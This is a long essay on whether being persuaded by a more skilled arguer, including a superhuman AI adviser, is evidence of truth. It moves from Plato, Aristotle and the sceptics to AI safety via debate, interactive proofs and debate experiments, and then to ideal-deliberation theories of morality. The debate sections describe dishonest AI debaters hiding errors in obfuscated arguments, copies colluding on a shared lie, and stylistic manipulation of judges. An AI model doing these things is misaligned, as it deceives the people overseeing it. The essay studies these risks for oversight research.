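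Answering questions has advantages over listening to a speech. The answerer can stop at any step he doubts, while a speaker may have made three more claims before a listener thinks of an objection. The answerer can also take an answer back. When Polus protests that Socrates has treated Gorgias unfairly, Socrates offers to let him withdraw any admission he thinks was a mistake, as long as Polus keeps his speeches short. Socrates says that he is as glad to be refuted as to refute someone, and that being refuted is the greater benefit.

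But a successful refutation shows only that the answerer's beliefs can't all be true, not which one is false. Suppose Ruth admits that her promise still binds her, that a promise binds only while someone is owed something, and that nobody can owe anything to the dead. These three claims are inconsistent. The adviser has led her to give up the first, but giving up the second or the third would make her just as consistent.

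An answerer may also agree to things for bad reasons. Socrates catches Gorgias in a contradiction by asking whether a student of rhetoric has to know what is just. Gorgias says that he would teach any student who didn't. Socrates then argues that someone who has learned building is a builder, so someone who has learned justice must be just, and would never misuse rhetoric as Gorgias had said some pupils do. Polus thinks Gorgias agreed only because he was ashamed to admit that he doesn't teach justice. Gorgias was one of the best speakers in Greece, but he also didn't challenge the comparison with building, even though people often know what is just and don't do it.

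### Adeimantus's objection

The most serious criticism of dialectic comes from Plato himself. In the *Republic*, Socrates has just argued, one question at a time, that philosophers should rule. Adeimantus replies that nobody could contradict him, but that listeners who aren't used to question and answer feel that each question leads them slightly astray. These small errors add up until they contradict what they said at first. They compare themselves to weak players of draughts, a board game, whom an expert gradually hems in until they can't move. They have no reply left, but they still think that "the truth is not affected by that outcome", in Paul Shorey's 1930s translation.

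In his *Introduction and Analysis*, the translator Benjamin Jowett points out that this complaint is modest. The beaten player knows he lost because he argues badly, but he may still have been right. Shorey's notes mention Hippias, another of Plato's characters, who grants every step of an argument and still mistrusts the conclusion.

Question and answer forces people to say yes or no, although they are surer of some answers than others. Suppose an answerer is 95% sure of each of 20 admissions, and his chances of being wrong about them are independent. He can honestly answer yes every time, but the chance that all 20 admissions are true is only about 36%. If the conclusion depends on all of them, he can reasonably doubt it even if he can't say which answer was wrong.

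The expert also chooses the questions. She can see where an answer will lead ten questions later, while a beginner can see only the question in front of him. Unlike a draughts player, he can take back a move, but he has to know which answer to retract, and the expert can probably trap him again from the new position. A strong draughts player beats a weak one with either colour. Similarly, if the expert could have led him to contradict himself whichever view he started with, his defeat is evidence that she is better at the game but not that his claim is true or false.

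Adeimantus then objects that, whatever the argument seems to prove, people can see that most of those who spend too long on philosophy become cranks or rascals, and that even the best of them become useless to their cities. Socrates agrees, and replies with a parable about a ship whose owner is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors quarrel over the helm, although none of them has learned to steer, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner, take over the ship, and praise anyone who is good at persuading or forcing the owner to let them rule. They call the true navigator a useless stargazer. Socrates concludes that if good philosophers are useless, the fault lies with those who don't know how to use them.

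The parable reasonably answers the point about useless philosophers, but it doesn't address the complaint about method. When Socrates later restates the objection, he includes that people feel compelled to agree with him and that they think badly of philosophers, but he leaves out the part about small errors adding up.

The parable even supports Adeimantus, because the owner can't tell a navigator from someone who is good at persuading him. His being persuaded is therefore no evidence that a sailor can steer. Socrates says that people who need a ruler should go to someone who knows how to rule, as the sick go to a doctor. But they first have to know who the doctor is, and the assembly in the *Gorgias* couldn't work that out.

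Plato comes closer to an answer elsewhere. Later in the *Republic*, Socrates wants to keep people away from dialectic until they are about 30, because the young treat it as a sport and end up believing nothing. In the *Theaetetus*, he imagines Protagoras asking for fairer treatment. Protagoras says that someone who is serious about a discussion, and not just trying to win it, should help the other person up when he stumbles and point out only the mistakes that are his own.

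This is probably the best reply to Adeimantus. An expert can tell a beginner which of his admissions matter most, warn him where they lead, and show him how he might have defended himself. But only an honest expert would do this. Question and answer can expose a bad argument between equals, even if both want to win. When one person is far more skilled, the method protects the weaker one only if the stronger one wants it to, so Ruth is no safer than she was before she started asking questions.

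Anyone who loses an argument can also raise Adeimantus's objection. The Liverpool merchant could have raised it against a pamphleteer no cleverer than himself. It is a better excuse the more unequal the two sides are, and Ruth and her adviser are about as unequal as two sides can be.

### Aristotle on the strength of truth

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, was more optimistic. His *Rhetoric* begins by claiming that what is true and just is naturally stronger than its opposite, so if a jury reaches the wrong verdict, the people who spoke for the right one must have argued badly. He wants speakers to be able to argue either side of a question so that they can see how things stand and answer unfair arguments, though they shouldn't persuade anyone of what is wrong. In his view, the facts don't support both sides equally well. He disapproves of stirring up a jury's anger or pity, which he compares to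 bending a ruler before using it.

In the earlier model of arguers searching for arguments, true claims are easier to defend, as Aristotle says, but only if other things are equal. If two arguers each search 10,000 candidates, the one defending the truth will nearly always find the stronger argument. But if one of them defends a falsehood against an ordinary person who has thought of a single argument for the truth, the case for the falsehood has an average strength of 3.85, and the case for the truth only 1. Aristotle would blame the ordinary speaker for the defeat, but the listener has still heard a stronger case for the falsehood.

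Aristotle also tried to make people harder to fool. His *Sophistical Refutations* sorts bad arguments into thirteen types, six that depend on language and seven that don't. He compares people who don't understand how words work to those who can't handle counters and get cheated by those who can. Shorey thinks Aristotle borrowed this image from Adeimantus and changed the game pieces into an accountant's counters.

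Plato's *Euthydemus* contains a famous argument that a man's dog is his father. The dog has puppies, so it is a father, and it is his, so it is his father. Nobody believes this, but it takes some thought to say what went wrong. The dog is the man's property and the puppies' father, which doesn't make it the man's father. Someone who has worked that out may spot the same mistake in an argument whose conclusion is less obviously false.

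This training would probably protect Ruth against many human arguers. But Aristotle warns that finding a fault at leisure is different from finding it quickly under questioning, which takes practice. A superhuman arguer would also know Aristotle's list and could look for mistakes that aren't on it.

### Carneades and Sextus on unanswered arguments

In 155 BC, Athens sent three philosophers to Rome to appeal against a fine. One was Carneades, the head of Plato's Academy, which had by then become sceptical about knowledge. According to the traditional story, he gave a public speech in praise of justice, and the next day he spoke just as powerfully against it. The senator Cato the Elder wanted the Senate to settle the Athenians' business quickly so that the philosophers would go home.

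The evidence for Carneades' two speeches in Rome, one defending justice and one attacking it, is poor. Carneades published nothing. Cicero wrote up the arguments about a century later in *On the Republic*, but he gave them to characters in an imaginary conversation, and large parts of the book are lost, though Lactantius, a Christian author of the early fourth century AD, summarized some of the missing material. Cicero puts the attack first so that the discussion ends with the defence, while Lactantius says Carneades defended justice first. Some historians doubt that he gave the two speeches at all, and nobody knows how many Romans he persuaded on either day.

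Carneades' surviving arguments against justice are still uncomfortable. After a shipwreck, a strong man sees a weaker one clinging to a plank that will hold only one of them. He is unjust if he takes the plank and a fool if he leaves it and drowns. A man selling a house with hidden faults must likewise choose between honesty and good sense. To be just, the Romans would have to give back everything they had conquered and return to living in huts. Lactantius says that Carneades did not want to discredit justice, only to show that its defenders had no secure arguments for it.

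If Carneades did speak on both days, he was more open than Ruth's adviser, because anyone who attended both speeches could see that being convinced by one proved little. Ancient sceptics thought that people should suspend judgment when the arguments on each side seem equally strong. But if being persuaded has a likelihood ratio of 1, it should leave a listener's odds unchanged, and those odds need not have been even. A Roman who had good reasons to value justice before Carneades arrived could keep them, and would have to become less confident only if those reasons turned out to depend on arguments Carneades had shown to be bad.

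Sextus Empiricus, a doctor and sceptic who probably lived in the second century AD, argues in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* that nobody should accept an argument just because it seems unanswerable today. He points out that before the founder of a philosophical school was born, nobody knew the argument that the school's members now find convincing, although on their view it was already sound. In the same way, he says, a sound argument against it may exist that nobody has found yet.

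Sextus is right that "I can't answer this" doesn't imply "this has no answer", but he could say the same about any argument, including Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The likelihood of an undiscovered answer matters. Mathematicians have checked Euclid's proof for over two thousand years, so the chance is tiny, whereas philosophers often find serious problems in arguments that once looked conclusive. Modern rules for discounting are at least attempts to specify how far to lower one's confidence. Ruth doesn't need to speculate about undiscovered arguments, because her adviser already has an argument for the other side.

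### The sophists' defence

Plato judged the sophists by whether they had knowledge. Isocrates, who ran a rival school in Athens, thought that was the wrong standard. In his *Antidosis*, a defence of his career written as a speech for an imaginary trial, he says that human beings can't attain a science that would tell them for certain what to do or say, so he calls people wise if their opinions usually lead them to the best course. He also points out that people use the same arguments when thinking a matter over alone as when trying to persuade others. If he is right, nobody can have the knowledge that Plato demands of speakers, and cities have to make decisions such as whether to go to war without it.

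The Athenian debate over Mytilene shows what opposed speeches can achieve. In 427 BC, after putting down a revolt in Mytilene, the Athenian Assembly voted to kill all the city's men and sent a ship with the order. According to the historian Thucydides, many Athenians regretted this the next day, so the Assembly met again. Cleon defended the decision, Diodotus opposed it, and Diodotus narrowly won. A second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre, though Athens still executed the men it considered most responsible. Diodotus argued mainly that killing everyone would do Athens no good, and he complained that even someone with good advice had to deceive the Assembly to be believed. Hearing opposed speeches gave the Athenians a chance to reverse their decision, but the Assembly had also listened to speeches before voting for the massacre.

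Several modern scholars have taken the sophists' side. In the nineteenth century, the historian George Grote argued that they were professional teachers, not a school of corrupters. G. B. Kerferd's *The Sophistic Movement* (1981) treats setting one argument against another as a serious technique, distinct from merely trying to win. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) defend rhetoric more generally. In *Change My View*, they suggest that conceding a point or showing empathy can help people weigh evidence they would otherwise dismiss. In 3,051 online debates, concession was the best predictor that someone would change their mind, while appeals to logic and evidence were associated with a slightly lower chance. An AI model labelled the tactics, and Freeborn and colleagues don't claim to have shown that concession caused the changes. They also didn't measure whether people moved towards the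 truth, and an adviser could use concessions just as well to make someone less wary of a bad argument.

Isocrates seems right about most practical decisions. When nobody has certain knowledge, hearing the best case on each side is usually better than hearing only one, and it may be the best method available. But when it worked for the Athenians, it did so because Cleon and Diodotus were roughly equal in skill and each wanted the other to lose. Both of Ruth's speeches come from the same adviser, which can decide how good to make each one.

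## Debate and proof procedures that do not rely on trust

Ruth's adviser can decide how good to make each of its speeches, but for some claims the quality of the speech makes no difference. In 1644, the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number, one that only 1 and the number itself divide. In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk about it in New York. According to a well-known story, he worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, then did a multiplication next to it:

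193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

The two results matched, and Cole sat down without saying a word. Finding the factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them by hand.

Computer scientists call evidence like this a certificate. It is easy to check, even when it is very hard to find. Cole's audience didn't need to know whether he was honest or how hard he had searched. If 2⁶⁷ − 1 had been prime, no such pair of numbers would have existed, so even a superhuman arguer could not have found one. Ruth's worst-case reliability is high for arithmetic like this.

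It is less obvious how an arguer could prove that something doesn't exist, short of showing the listener every place it might be.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof lets the listener ask questions whose answers a cheat couldn't prepare. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe it as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. It needs two properties:

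- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover will very probably convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her.

A checking procedure is sound if provers can rarely convince the checker of a false claim, whatever their skill or motives. This differs from the soundness of an argument, which requires valid steps and true premises. If an honest prover convinces the checker of a true claim at least 99% of the time, and no prover convinces it of a false one more than 1% of the time, then the checker's being convinced has a likelihood ratio of at least 99 in favor of the claim.

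The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if one can be turned into the other by moving its dots without adding or removing lines. An arguer can prove that two graphs have the same structure by saying which dot in one matches which dot in the other. Proving that they differ is harder, because with 50 dots in each graph there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible matchings to rule out.

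Suppose the adviser claims that two graphs differ, and Ruth can't tell. She can test the claim using a method that Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised in the 1980s:

1. Ruth secretly tosses a coin. She copies the first graph if it lands heads and the second if it lands tails.
2. She moves the dots of her copy around at random and shows it to the adviser.
3. The adviser says which graph she copied.

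If the graphs differ in structure, a capable adviser can always work out which one was shuffled. If they have the same structure, a shuffled copy of one is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of the other, so the adviser can only guess. Intelligence doesn't help, because the copy contains no information about the coin toss. A cheating adviser passes each round half the time, so its chance of passing all 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

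Passing the test therefore has a likelihood ratio of about a million. If Ruth had given the claim a probability of 1 in 1,000, she should now be about 99.9% sure of it, although she still has no idea how the graphs differ. Someone with no sense of taste could use the same method to test a claim that two ciders taste different, by pouring them out of the taster's sight and asking which cider is in each glass.

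An adviser that could take the whole test about 730,000 times would have an even chance of passing at least once by luck. Ruth could ask for 40 rounds instead of 20, which would reduce a cheat's chance to about one in a trillion per attempt. Each extra round offsets a doubling in the number of attempts. By adding rounds, she can make the test as strict as she likes, which she couldn't do with ordinary arguments.

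She has to keep the coin toss secret. If the adviser could see the coin, or guess the result from her manner, it would pass the test even if the graphs were the same.

### Proofs that depend on human judgement

Interactive proofs work for much more than problems about graphs. Adi Shamir showed that a prover can convince a much weaker verifier of the answer to any problem in a large class called PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes.

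However, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that these results need mathematically precise tasks. Its example of a task that is not precise in this way is drafting a long legal contract, where people have to judge whether each passage is right. Theorists represent this judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. Shamir's theorem does not hold in general when the problem can include questions to a black box.

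Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 of its sentences are, and a dishonest prover has hidden one bad sentence among them. A reader who checks 100 sentences at random has a 1% chance of finding it. To be nearly certain of finding it, she would have to read almost the whole contract.

Chen and colleagues prove that a single untrusted prover can still be enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning it would not change if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. Suppose the verdict on a contract could change only if at least 5% of the judgements were wrong. To reverse it, a prover would have to misreport the judgements on at least 500 of the contract's 10,000 sentences, and a reader who checked 100 sentences at random would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one false report. The full method is more complicated, partly because later questions may depend on earlier answers.

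Chen and colleagues add that human judgement is error-prone anyway, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. This is reasonable when a conclusion rests on many small judgements. But Ruth's conclusion may depend on a single judgement, such as whether anyone can owe a debt to the dead.

A verifier could instead bring in a second prover who has a reason to find the bad sentence.

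### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two equally able systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and one system's win is the other's loss. The systems choose their own answers, so both may give the same one.

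In one of their examples, the question is how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. There are 168 below 1,000. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 170, and the judge can't count them. Alice must say how many are below 500 and how many are above it. The true figures are 95 and 73, and hers have to add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in half too. After about ten rounds, she is making a false claim about a single number, for example that 91 is prime. The judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins.

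The judge only had to add and check one number. For primes up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 rounds. If Alice had said 168 and given the right count for each range, Bob would have had no false claim to pick, and she would have won.

Irving and colleagues also tried a version in ordinary language, in which two people debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog before a judge who couldn't see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. An honest debater might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit this, so he says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie successfully once the players knew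 how to play.

They compare debate with the classes of problem that computer scientists study. A judge who hears no statements can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. If one adviser can give her a single statement, she can also check certificates like Cole's. With two debaters, Alice wins if:

there is a statement x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, there is a statement x₂ such that, for every reply y₂, … the judge agrees with her

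If the number of statements in a debate can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the problem includes questions to a black box. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge also has little to read, because any problem that debate can settle can be settled in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

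Irving and colleagues call this comparison an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. In their only formal experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and neither could misreport one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when it didn't.

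The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The earlier model of arguers searching for arguments gives this some support, since the side defending the truth nearly always finds the stronger argument if both search equally hard. Ruth couldn't tell which argument was stronger, but in a debate she only has to judge one disputed step instead of comparing the two cases as a whole. An opponent as clever as the liar chooses that step because it is the hardest for the liar to defend.

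Plato's method of question and answer protected a beginner only if the expert wanted it to. Debate relies on a rival instead of the expert's goodwill, so the rival has to be about as strong as the expert. If one debater is much better, it can tell lies that the other can't refute. Two copies of one AI system would be evenly matched, but they might also cooperate. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, because they could then agree on the same lie.

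### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can win the debate about primes because he can work out which half contains the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

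The number that Cole factored can illustrate the problem. In 1876, the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors, and for the next 27 years mathematicians couldn't name any. Suppose a dishonest debater in 1880 claims that the number is prime. To prove this, she would only need to rule out factors from 2 up to its square root, which is about 12 billion. She splits the numbers in that span into 1,000 ranges of about 12 million each and says that none of the ranges contains a factor.

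She is wrong about exactly one range, the one containing 193,707,721. Her opponent knows from Lucas's work that she must be wrong about at least one, but he has to pick a range to dispute and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one. If he picks another, the debate will end with a number that isn't a factor, and he will lose. The liar doesn't need to know where the factor is either.

In this case, the opponent could have explained Lucas's proof to the judge. But a debater may know that a claim is false for reasons the judge can't follow. The judge can't side with anyone who says an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument.

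Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In this method, the debater must be able to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can then examine those steps instead of a summary of each range, and the judge has to check only a small, fixed number of them, however long the argument is. An honest debater can win without doing much more work than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

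When people's judgements vary by chance, the method guarantees only that the honest side wins more often than not. If it wins two debates in three, the majority result of 101 debates will be right more than 99.9% of the time, provided the mistakes are independent. Repeating the debate won't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

The full argument may also be too long. In the example from 1880, it would contain about 12 billion divisions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument may be short enough for an AI to follow, while the version a person could judge is too long for the AI to write out. Debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscation a risk again.

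In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) handle this by no longer requiring the opponent to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, assigns each part a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

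In a simplified version of the 1880 debate, the estimator could say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, but that the 1,000 claims can't all be true. The liar has to say which of these probabilities is wrong. She knows no more than he does about where the factor is, so she can't expect to gain by disputing any of them. In general, an honest estimator with computing power similar to the prover's can win on average against a dishonest prover.

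This protection means that some correct arguments lose. Suppose a different number is prime, and an honest prover tries to show it by ruling out factors in 1,000 ranges. The estimator can again give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, and these small doubts together are enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. To win, she needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A prover's win is therefore good evidence for her claim, but a loss may show only that she had no stable argument for it.

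Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust unstable arguments when the judgements behind them are imprecise. Stability was difficult to define correctly. A faulty definition made the main theorem in an earlier version of their paper wrong, and three of them later found and corrected the mistake.

### Experiments with judges

These theorems assume a judge who gets simple steps right, and experiments are needed to show how well real judges do. In studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this advantage weakens when judges can see the passage. Some of the advantage probably came from the debaters finding relevant evidence rather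 than exposing bad reasoning.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people without using a hidden passage. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Before choosing again, some read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and others talked to a single copy that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

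Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The single-adviser result fits the earlier finding that a chatbot arguing for an assigned side can persuade people of true and false claims about equally well.

The study divided 507 participants among five conditions, and the percentages imply that only 92 people were in this debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve. The difference between the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could be due to chance. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that debate is better than a single adviser.

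Even at face value, a judge's verdict after a debate was fairly weak evidence of the truth. Participants were about 1.4 times as likely to choose a true statement as a false one (57.6 ÷ 42.4). With a single adviser, the ratio was about 0.95. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, a ratio of about 2.8 for the confident group. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after reading a debate made no real difference.

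Elasky and colleagues used AI models as both debaters and judges, on programming and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, and another could agree with it or criticise it. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to accept its objections on its word. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism.

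*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changes of style that the researchers had first screened for an effect on AI judges moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. A superhuman debater would presumably be better at swaying judges through style. An equally able opponent could do the same for the other side, but the two effects would cancel out exactly only by luck.

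### Debating the orchard

Suppose Ruth finds a second adviser as able as the first, and the two debate whether she may sell. The first says that a promise binds only while someone is owed something, and that nobody can owe anything to the dead. The second objects that spreading lies about a dead man wrongs him. The first replies that it wrongs only his family. The second asks Ruth to imagine a man who died with no family or friends, and a neighbour who falsely tells everyone that he was a thief. The debaters now disagree about whether the neighbour has wronged the dead man, and Ruth has to decide.

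The debate has narrowed as it should, but its last step is harder to settle than whether 91 is prime. Two people who disagree about 91 can divide it by 7, but Ruth and her brother would have no similar way to settle a disagreement about whether the neighbour has wronged the dead man. This question may be easier than the one about the orchard, because Ruth has no money at stake and no father involved. But it is still a moral question, and the intuition she would use to answer it is part of what philosophers disagree about.

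The theorems about debate treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. At best, a sound debate would lead Ruth to the conclusion she would have reached by judging every step of a full argument herself. This would stop her adviser from getting a bad step past her just because she hadn't noticed it. But the debate couldn't correct mistakes in her own judgement of the steps. If the Liverpool merchant had judged a debate about the slave trade that came down to whether an enslaved person's suffering counted as much as his own son's, he might have given the wrong answer with complete confidence.

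Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it would work for complex moral questions, because people may be unwilling to give up wrong moral views. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and measuring whether debates with two or three steps reduce the bias. Researchers could do this without knowing the answer to every moral question if they could recognise some biases, such as judging the same act differently depending on who benefits.

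Ruth's worst-case reliability matters here too, because a dishonest debater will try to steer the discussion towards a simple moral case that she misjudges, and her mistake there could decide the whole debate. The honest debater can resist only if there is an equally important case that Ruth would judge correctly. Asking her about several similar cases, or asking other people, would do little to counter a prejudice that everyone in the district shared.

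Moral arguments may be hard to divide up. Alice's figures for the two halves have to add up to her total, so an error in the total means an error in at least one half. But Ruth may have to weigh her father's wishes, the district's need for a clinic and her aunt's reliance on the promise, and the importance of one may depend on the others. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the considerations and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but may not work in general. A debater might describe each consideration fairly and still give the wrong verdict, without making a mistake his opponent could point to.

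A debate could still help Ruth with much of her question. If the first adviser says that the clinic can't go anywhere else, the second can name another site, and Ruth can go and look at it. If the first uses "nobody is owed anything" in two senses, the second has a reason to point this out, whereas a single adviser arguing for the sale has a reason not to. The second would also have strong reason to mention her aunt. Ruth can check each of these objections once somebody has raised it. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that she might get much of this benefit from one independent critic, as long as she checked its objections herself.

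Ruth could at least find out whether the debate was settling the part she can't check. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for her opinion after each statement. If Ruth still changes her mind every time an adviser speaks, the winner may just be whichever one spoke last. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle and can defend that answer against an opponent. Either adviser could then win by showing Ruth that her answer depends on what she thinks about the neighbour and the dead man, and that neither adviser can show her what to think about them.

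## Whether moral truth can be defined by ideal deliberation

The debate over the orchard depended on whether Ruth thinks a liar wrongs a dead man who left no family or friends. She might answer badly because she is tired, misinformed or prejudiced. Several philosophers think that a moral claim is true because people would accept it under ideal conditions, such as knowing every relevant fact, having unlimited time and making no mistakes in logic. These accounts are attractive because they explain how people can be wrong about morality without supposing that moral facts exist independently of anyone's judgement. But a superhuman arguer threatens these accounts because they make moral truth depend on what convinces people.

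### The accounts

In Roderick Firth's influential 1952 theory, an act is wrong if any ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no personal stake in the matter, is calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth didn't include knowledge of moral facts because it would be circular to define wrongness by the reactions of someone who already knew what was wrong.

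Richard Brandt applied a similar idea to desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly and vividly calling to mind all the relevant information. If Ruth wanted to keep the orchard only because she feared her father's ghost, her desire probably wouldn't survive. Brandt then defined wrong acts as those forbidden by the moral code that fully rational people would support for their society.

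John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. She starts from considered judgements, which exclude any she makes while upset or while she stands to gain. Ruth's opinion about selling might not qualify, but her opinion about the slandered dead man would. Rawls used this method to justify principles of justice and deliberately left aside whether they were true. The method becomes a definition of moral truth only if someone adds that principles are true because people would reach them this way.

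Jürgen Habermas appealed to discussion among people rather than one person's reflection. In his view, a norm is valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Ideally, anyone may take part, question any claim and introduce new ones, nobody uses threats or deception, and participants are swayed only by "the unforced force of the better argument". Habermas later gave up this sort of definition for truths about the physical world but kept it for moral rightness.

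Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith adds that such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances.

According to Sharon Street's constructivism, something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Ruth's promise gives her a reason to keep the orchard if that follows from the facts and the rest of what she values. The same promise might not give a reason to somebody with different values, and Street doesn't require the two to converge.

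Yudkowsky (2004) made a proposal of this kind for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggesting that a superintelligent AI should carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured in one another's company. Only wishes that these improved versions of people broadly shared would count. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the corresponding theory of what "right" means. On this theory, asking what is right is asking what one would want after learning every fact, weighing every argument, and coming to understand and control oneself completely.

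### A dilemma for these accounts

The accounts that define moral truth share roughly this form:

a moral claim is true if, only if, and because people would accept it after deliberating under ideal conditions

Suppose the ideal conditions allow Ruth's adviser to take part. If it argued that she may sell the orchard, the deliberators would agree, and their agreement would make this true. The same would happen if it argued the opposite, so if it chose its side by tossing a coin, whether Ruth's promise bound her would depend on the toss. Until now, the adviser's success has been poor evidence because it could persuade people of a false claim. On this definition, it would be infallible about ethics in the way an absolute monarch is about the law, because any moral claim it persuaded ideal deliberators to accept would thereby be true.

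Now suppose the conditions exclude the adviser. The theorist needs a reason for this, but can't say that the adviser leads people away from the moral truth, because on this account ideal deliberation determines that truth. The theorist might say that the adviser uses bad arguments, but then the definition is circular if a good argument is defined as one that ideal deliberators would accept, or as one that leads to a true moral conclusion.

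Plato's *Euthyphro* raises a similar difficulty by asking whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. If ideal deliberators accept a conclusion because there is a good argument for it, the argument seems to be what matters, and their acceptance is only a sign that the argument is good.

The dilemma doesn't show that every such account must fail, because an account could avoid circularity by using standards of good argument that are neither moral nor based on what anyone accepts. For example, it could require true factual premises, valid steps, and words that keep the same meaning throughout. But these standards may be too weak to stop the adviser from choosing the conclusion.

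### Two arguers and two end points

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose an ideal Ruth knows all the facts and never reasons invalidly. She accepts the principle that nobody can owe anything to the dead, and her conviction has strength 6. Two of her other judgements conflict with it. She judges with strength 5 that her promise still binds her, and with strength 7 that the man who slanders his dead neighbour fails to give the neighbour something he owes him.

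When she notices a conflict, she keeps the stronger conviction and gives up the weaker one. If the principle survives a conflict, its strength rises by 2, because it has passed a test.

One arguer starts with the promise. The principle outweighs Ruth's belief that her promise binds her, 6 to 5, so she gives up that belief, and the principle rises to 8. The arguer then brings up the slander, and the principle is again stronger, 8 to 7. She ends up believing that she owes the dead nothing and may sell.

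Another arguer starts with the slander. The principle loses by 7 to 6, and Ruth gives it up. Nothing now conflicts with her judgement about the promise, so she ends up believing she must keep the orchard.

Both versions of Ruth know the same facts, have considered the same two cases and have followed the same rule. Each has consistent beliefs and can explain why the other went wrong. One thinks debts to the dead are a comforting fiction, while the other thinks the living find it convenient to forget them. Neither arguer has said anything false. Ideal deliberation could therefore lead Ruth to either view, and whoever chooses the order of the cases determines which one she accepts.

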